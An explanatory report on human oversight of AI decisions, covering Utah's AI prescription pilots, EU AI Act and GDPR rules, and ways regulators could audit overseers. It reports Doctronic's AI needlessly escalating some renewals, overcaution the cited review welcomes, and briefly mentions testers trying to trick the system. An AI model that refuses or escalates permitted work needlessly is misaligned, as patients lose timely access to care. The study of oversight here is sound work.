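Nolla's AI has a harder task than Doctronic's in one respect, because it must judge whether the patient has acne, while a doctor has already diagnosed Doctronic's patients. But its mistakes should usually do less harm, because it can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and that doctors' review becomes less strict in three stages.

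For the 80th patient, a physician must approve the AI's proposed treatment before the patient can get it. For the 300th, the AI issues the prescription and a physician reviews it later, when the patient may already be using the cream. For the 5,000th, a physician may never see the prescription unless it is in that week's sample. Doctronic's agreement has the same three stages with larger numbers.

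| | Nolla | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription before issue | Patients 1–100 | Patients 1–250 |
| A doctor reviews every decision afterwards | Patients 101–500 | Patients 251–1,250 |
| A doctor reviews a sample | Weekly | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The plan for Doctronic's second stage may have changed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will review a 10% sample of cases in that stage, rather than all of them.

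Nolla's AI needs approval to act for its first 100 patients, and Doctronic's for its first 250. During this period each system is an adviser, at level 5 of the automation scale. Afterwards it has bounded autonomy, at level 7. It acts first and informs a doctor later, so a doctor who disagrees can only limit any harm the action causes.

Utah's draft law, published on 24 November 2026, makes the same distinction. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, with authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample or checking afterwards does not count, and neither does approval by clinicians who are too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge each case. Even the first stage would therefore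 fall short of this definition if the doctor were clicking through a long queue. Systems that act without meaningful review could operate only under a state agreement.

Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic physician will still be listed as the prescriber once the AI decides independently. A patient reading the label could reasonably assume that a doctor had made the decision. The state has agreed not to discipline doctors whose only role is to be listed as the prescriber.

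The pilot moves from one stage to the next based on the number of patients. Doctronic must report how often doctors agree with the AI, but the pilot agreement sets no minimum rate. According to News From The States, the Office can modify or cancel the pilot if safety benchmarks are not met, so the pilot's future depends largely on how the Office judges the results.

### What a run of error-free cases can show

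Suppose Nolla's physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients. If the true rate of serious errors is p, and each case is independent, the chance of n cases in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with the data at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

| Patients without a serious error | Highest compatible rate | Serious errors in 10,000 later patients at that rate |
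|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |

The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but a sample of 100 patients is too small to show that. A possible rate of 3% may be tolerable for an acne cream that the patient can stop using if it irritates the skin, but a possible 1.2% is more worrying for a blood thinner.

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limits double, to 6% after 100 patients and 1.2% after 500. They could realistically miss some, since doctors in the experiments with planted AI errors often did. Utah's reviewers also depend on what the AI wrote down, and if it never asked about a new symptom, its record may still look complete. Some harm also appears only weeks after the review.

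It also assumes that later patients resemble earlier ones. The first people to try an online prescriber may be healthier or more careful with forms than those who come later. Doctronic's 250 patients could be spread over about 190 drugs, so the record may provide almost no evidence about any one drug. If 20 patients took a particular drug without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors for that drug could still be as high as 14%.

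Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, and it hopes to add drugs to the list. After either change, the system's past record would be weaker evidence of how well it works now. A cautious regulator could require doctors to approve prescriptions again for a while after each major update.

Checking a small sample of prescriptions is a slow way to detect a decline in their quality. Suppose, with an invented number, that a doctor checks ten of Nolla's prescriptions a week and an update raises the rate of serious errors from 0.6% to 3%. Even a perfect reviewer would have only a 70% chance of seeing at least one serious error in the next four weeks. Seeing one would be weak evidence of a decline, because the chance of seeing at least one in four weeks was already 21% at the old rate.

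### The first results

The published results come from Doctronic's first five months, when doctors still approved every renewal. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. For the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

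For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out roughly as follows:

| | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second doctor agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Neither doctor agreed with the AI | 22 |
| AI escalated, doctor agreed that it should | 193 |
| AI escalated, doctor thought it overly cautious | 87 |

If the AI had acted alone, those 22 renewals would have gone straight to a pharmacy. The doctors wanted more information and might then have approved them, so the renewals were not necessarily harmful.

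The 97% agreement figure is biased in the AI's favor because a second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had questioned. That second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second doctor would probably have questioned some of the 655 approved cases too. The doctors also worked for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent review.

When the AI declined to recommend renewal, the patient got a telehealth appointment with a human, according to a review quoted by Human Progress, which called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Removing the 87 needless escalations would save doctors' time, but loosening the threshold to do so would probably also remove some of the 193 that doctors thought justified.

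About three months into the trial, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the cases where its doctors and AI disagreed as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses, but the Office thought these were unlikely to harm typical users. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

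Few patients took part. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first stage after seven months, so either fewer than 250 people had used it or doctors had kept approving renewals for longer than the agreement required.

### Access against oversight

Supporters argue that without AI renewals, patients would often get no renewal at all. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic notes that all but five of Utah's counties have at least some areas with a shortage of primary care doctors, and that doctors often renew long-term prescriptions without speaking to the patient. Medical Economics (2026) quotes the company's example of someone who has taken the same blood pressure drug for two years. Renewing it takes little judgement, but the patient may go without the drug while waiting for approval.

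Some of the company's figures are less persuasive. It cites an average wait of about 26 days for new patients to see a doctor in big cities, but people who need a renewal have usually seen a doctor already. Co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medicines, and about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. But the 30% includes people who cannot afford the drug, and a faster renewal does not help them pay for it. The pilot has no comparison group of patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions in the usual way, so it will be hard to tell how many lapses the AI prevents.

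In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension and complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day. Officials replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026) and related statements that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a physician still reviewed every renewal. Physician review addresses fears about patients in the first stage, but not about what happens when that review ends. The Office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

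The state has meanwhile expanded the programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

It is also unclear who would pay for a serious mistake. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. But Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not yet settled whether a company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Under Utah's draft law, if a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, patients could sue whoever controls it as if that party were a health care provider.

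For AI that only advises, the draft would presume that a clinician who followed a wrong output acted properly, unless the clinician could reasonably have detected the error. Clinicians who reject good advice may fare worse. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. The figure fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A doctor who fears a lawsuit could therefore find it safer to accept an AI's advice than to override it.

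## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act concentrates on the organisations around the reviewer, whereas Utah's draft law defines when a clinician's review is meaningful. Under the Act, a company that develops a high-risk AI system (the provider) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The organisation that uses the system (the deployer) must choose competent overseers and support them. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing whether people are creditworthy.

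The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest, but an older rule in its data protection law already limits fully automated decisions.

### The five abilities in Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five abilities that a high-risk system must give its overseers. Suppose a bank employee oversees an AI that recommends whether to grant loans.

| The overseer must be able to | For example, the employee | What could go wrong |
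|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for faults | Knows that the developers tested the AI on few self-employed people | The AI slowly gets worse and nobody notices |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Knows that people tend to accept a machine's advice | The employee knows this and accepts bad advice anyway |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knows whether a score of 60 means a 60% chance of repayment | The employee mistakes a ranking for a probability |
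| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Grants a loan that the AI advised refusing | Managers punish employees who disagree with the AI |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Pauses all refusals after a faulty update | The employee learns of the fault weeks later |

The provider has to supply these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", and oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider could argue that a system that only gives advice needs lighter measures, although Article 14 uses systems that make recommendations as its main example of where automation bias matters.

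The duty concerning automation bias is probably the weakest of the five, because it requires awareness of the bias but not resistance to it. Skitka's students knew that their flight aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts too much of this duty on providers, that it neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty will likely be difficult to enforce. A regulator can easily check whether a manual warns about automation bias, but not whether an employee is still mindful of the warning when reviewing the 200th application of the day.

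Article 14 adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The exception covers many of the situations where a false match could do the most harm, for example by leading to a wrongful arrest.

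The word "separately" leaves open whether the second person may know the first person's answer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses both arrangements in its guidance on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). If the two people work without seeing each other's answers, neither can sway the other, but both could still defer to the same computer match, just as two radiologists can both be reassured by the same AI score.

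### What the deployer must provide

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An employee who understands credit has the competence, but may lack the authority if a manager must approve every override.

Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. The law in effect also creates a manual trigger, because deployers must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system if they have reason to think that its normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

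Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum workload, and Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. The bank could therefore give its employee 20 seconds per application and claim to comply, unless a regulator or court decides that "necessary support" includes enough time. The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on both articles, which could settle this question.

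### When the duties apply

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

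Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the same model, so if a provider first sells a loan adviser in November 2027, a bank could buy an identical copy in 2029 without either side taking on the new duties. Providers update most AI systems often, so many exemptions may not last long, depending on which updates count as significant. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed significantly.

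The same regulation weakened a more general duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who use AI knew enough about it, and now they have to take measures to support that knowledge. The separate requirement in Article 26 to choose trained overseers remains.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a study from the French data protection regulator CNIL, lists three exceptions: the person has consented, the processing is necessary for a contract, or a law explicitly allows it. When an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the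 decision.

The word "solely" suggests that an organisation could easily avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this workaround in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), it was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22.

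SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells this score to banks, which formally decide whether to lend. The Court rejected the argument that SCHUFA had only prepared a decision and so fell outside Article 22. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". If only the bank's final step counted as the decision, people would lose protection at the stage where the automated processing took place.

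The Court therefore held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to begin, carry out or end a contract with the person. The judgment did not ban credit scoring. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case returned to the German court, which had to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

An AI adviser's output can therefore count in law as a decision, even if the supplier calls it a recommendation and a person signs every letter. The ruling concerned a score passed from one company to another. Where a bank runs its own AI, it is more natural to ask whether its employees' involvement is real. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends examining the authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence of the person involved.

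The phrase "draws strongly" has no numerical threshold, and a high rate of agreement with the score does not by itself show that a bank draws strongly on it. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If its employees would have refused 95 of them without seeing the score, the score changed almost no outcomes. If they would have refused 60, it probably decided the outcome for 37 people. A bank could estimate the score's influence by having employees judge a random sample of applications before they see the score.

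Barot summarizes the case by saying the Court found that bank employees' intervention was not meaningful. This is somewhat imprecise, because the ruling depends on how strongly the bank relies on the score, not on how carefully a particular employee reads the file.

### Job seekers in Poland

A public system in Poland shows how an override right can exist formally but hardly in practice. According to the EDPS, Polish employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, based on data such as their age, education and work history. The category determined how much help a person got. Advisers supervised the algorithm and had the authority to change a person's category.

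Advisers had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. The system presented its results in a way that made them hard to check against a client's circumstances. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The EDPS gives no override rate but concludes that the advisers could not intervene meaningfully.

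If the AI Act had applied, most of these conditions would have been grounds for a complaint. Article 26 requires overseers to have training and authority, and Article 14 requires that they be able to interpret the output. But an inspector who read only the official rules would have found a human supervisor with a right to override. To discover the problem, the inspector would have had to ask advisers what happened when they used that right. The Act might also not cover an algorithm this simple, since it regulates AI, whereas the EDPS's guidance covers automated decisions of any kind.

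An adviser, like a doctor who fears a lawsuit, may find it safer to accept the computer's category than to change it. Barot adds that employees have more to lose by disagreeing with the algorithm if their organisation treats it as responsible for the decision.

### Whether overseers correct discrimination

The Polish advisers might have done well with more time and freedom. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals correct an AI's discrimination when they are free to reject its advice. In its experiment, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some got no AI advice, and the others got recommendations either from an AI that discriminated or from one that the researchers had programmed to be fair. The researchers then held interviews and workshops with some of the participants.

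The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the research centre, reports that participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it. An earlier EU Policy Lab account (2024) instead emphasises that participants largely ignored the AI's advice.

Both accounts can be true if participants gave either AI a small and equal weight. Let w be the weight they give to the advice. As a simple model, the gap between men's and women's success rates is

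w × (the AI's gap) + (1 − w) × (the participants' own gap).

Suppose participants working alone favour men by 6 percentage points and give the AI's advice a weight of 0.3. A discriminatory AI that favours men by 20 points raises the final gap to 10.2 points, while a fair AI that favours neither sex lowers it to 4.2. These invented numbers reproduce the pattern. People who mostly ignore the AI still discriminate more when it is discriminatory, and they keep most of their own bias when it is fair. In a conference paper on the study, Gaudeul and colleagues likewise report that both excessive trust in the AI and reluctance to use it played a part.

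People who review one application at a time may be unable to spot discrimination, so a bank that wants to catch it should also have someone examine its results as a whole.

Better statistics might not be enough. In the interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The EDPS notes that they did so even when nobody had stated those interests. Article 26 requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, but they can use all three to serve an employer that benefits from the discrimination.

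### Oversight as an excuse for a bad system

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that people usually cannot do what oversight policies expect of them. Green concludes that requiring a human reviewer does little to prevent harm, but makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use and lets the agency and the software company shift responsibility to the reviewer.

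The EDPS's account of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, fits this argument. The system sometimes recommended unsafe treatments. Its makers relied on doctors to catch these errors, but many doctors lacked the time and the understanding of the system to challenge it.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could refuse approval. The EDPS also recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment, and says authorities should ban systems that violate fundamental rights rather than add a human reviewer to them.

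According to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and to describe how they will carry out human oversight. But the bank in the example could describe its reviewers' duties in detail without testing whether the reviewers catch mistakes.

Relying on proof in advance has two problems. A short trial may overstate how well reviewers perform, since attention can fade as the work becomes routine. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* therefore calls for continuous assessment of whether human control works. The rule could also protect bad human decisions, because an agency that fails to prove its case goes back to employees working unaided, whose accuracy may never have been tested. A fair comparison would hold unaided employees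 to the same standard as those working with AI.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish has a well-known term for Green's concern about responsibility, the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, an operator who had little control over a technology can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology's reputation.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. Uber had given the driver the kind of long, uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge warned about. The EDPS recounts that investigators also found that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers were paying attention. Blaming only the driver would have left both problems in place for the next driver.

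The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual overseer, so it does not itself create a moral crumple zone. An employer could still create one by naming an employee as the responsible overseer and giving that person 400 cases a day. The EDPS recommends investigating the causes of a failure throughout the organisation. If an overseer missed an alert, investigators should ask how many other alerts were on the screen and who decided that number was acceptable.

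### The case for a legal right to override

Overrides often make decisions less accurate, as they did for about 90% of the bail judges. A legal right to override can still be worth having for reasons other than average accuracy.

People need to be able to contest decisions about them. If a bank refuses a loan because its records confuse the applicant with someone else, the applicant needs to reach a person who can examine the evidence and reverse the refusal. Appeals also work as a kind of escalation, because people who appeal often have information that the AI lacked, so the AI is probably wrong more often in these cases than in others. Appeals help only those who know that an AI was involved and have time to complain, which is why the duty to inform them matters.

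Accountability is another reason for human oversight. A court can ask an official to justify a decision, and can hold the agency responsible if the official had no good reason. If nobody had the authority to decide otherwise, the agency can more easily blame the software. Oversight provides this accountability only if the official has real authority to disagree, because otherwise the official just takes the blame for a decision they could not change.

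Finally, rules and training data cannot anticipate everything. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare applicant whose hardship appears in no record. In the hard-stop trial in Philadelphia, a rule that suited most patients delayed urgent treatment for four others. Such cases may be disastrous for the people concerned even when they are too rare to affect average accuracy.

None of these reasons conflicts with Green's proposal. A bank can have a duty to provide customers with a human who may reverse a refusal, and also a duty to give the regulator evidence that its AI is good enough without one. Offering the human as a substitute for that evidence is a mistake. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) similarly advises that any system needing frequent intervention to avoid harm should not be used until it is fixed.

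### What an authority could inspect

The EDPS wrote the checklist so that EU institutions could assess themselves, and states that it is not a formal test of compliance. But an outside authority could verify many of its items.

**Time per case.** The checklist calls for a maximum workload per shift and for measuring overseers' reaction times. Barot's review found that people with very little time to decide tend to follow the algorithm. An inspector can check the workload with simple arithmetic. If an employee handles 120 applications in six hours, each gets three minutes on average. If reading a file properly takes five minutes, the employee can have read at most 72 of them, or 60%, even if the bank's policy requires reading them all. The inspector should also look at performance targets. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, managers rewarded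 employees for the number of notices they issued, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

To assess whether overseers have the power to disagree with the system, the authority could check whether their job descriptions mention overriding, whether an override takes more steps than an acceptance, and whether they can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Interviews would be essential, because a manager's informal ban on overriding, like those in Poland, would not appear in the software.

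An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate alone doesn't show whether officers deferred to the system too readily, so an inspector would need to compare the overrides with what happened later, including successful appeals. Setting a target for the override rate would make oversight worse, because employees could meet it by rejecting good advice.

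The checklist suggests auditing a fixed share of decisions, such as 10%, and including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. A 10% sample can easily miss rare faults. If a fault affects five people, a random sample has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one of them. If it affects 20, the chance is 88%. The EDPS therefore recommends checking more of the high-risk and low-confidence cases.

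Airport security software sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into an X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. The checklist recommends planting errors in a similar way to test people who oversee automated decisions, and recording their accuracy and speed, as long as the tests harm no one. The results are the most direct evidence an authority could ask for, and Anthropic's test with planted commands showed that they can fall far short of what a company might assume.

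Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of how many the bank's employees catch. If they catch 30 out of 50, their true detection rate could be from about 46% to 72%. If they catch 300 out of 500, the range narrows to between 56% and 64%. The test should include correct recommendations so that the bank can also count needless overrides.

An authority could also examine whether employees form their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. Barot favours this, or an arrangement in which a person and an AI decide independently and someone else settles disagreements. The experiments with doctors give only mixed support for forming a judgement first, so an authority should not treat it as proof of good oversight. Barot also doubts that an organisation could satisfy EU law by letting another algorithm choose which cases people see, as learning to defer does, unless people also check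 that algorithm's choices.
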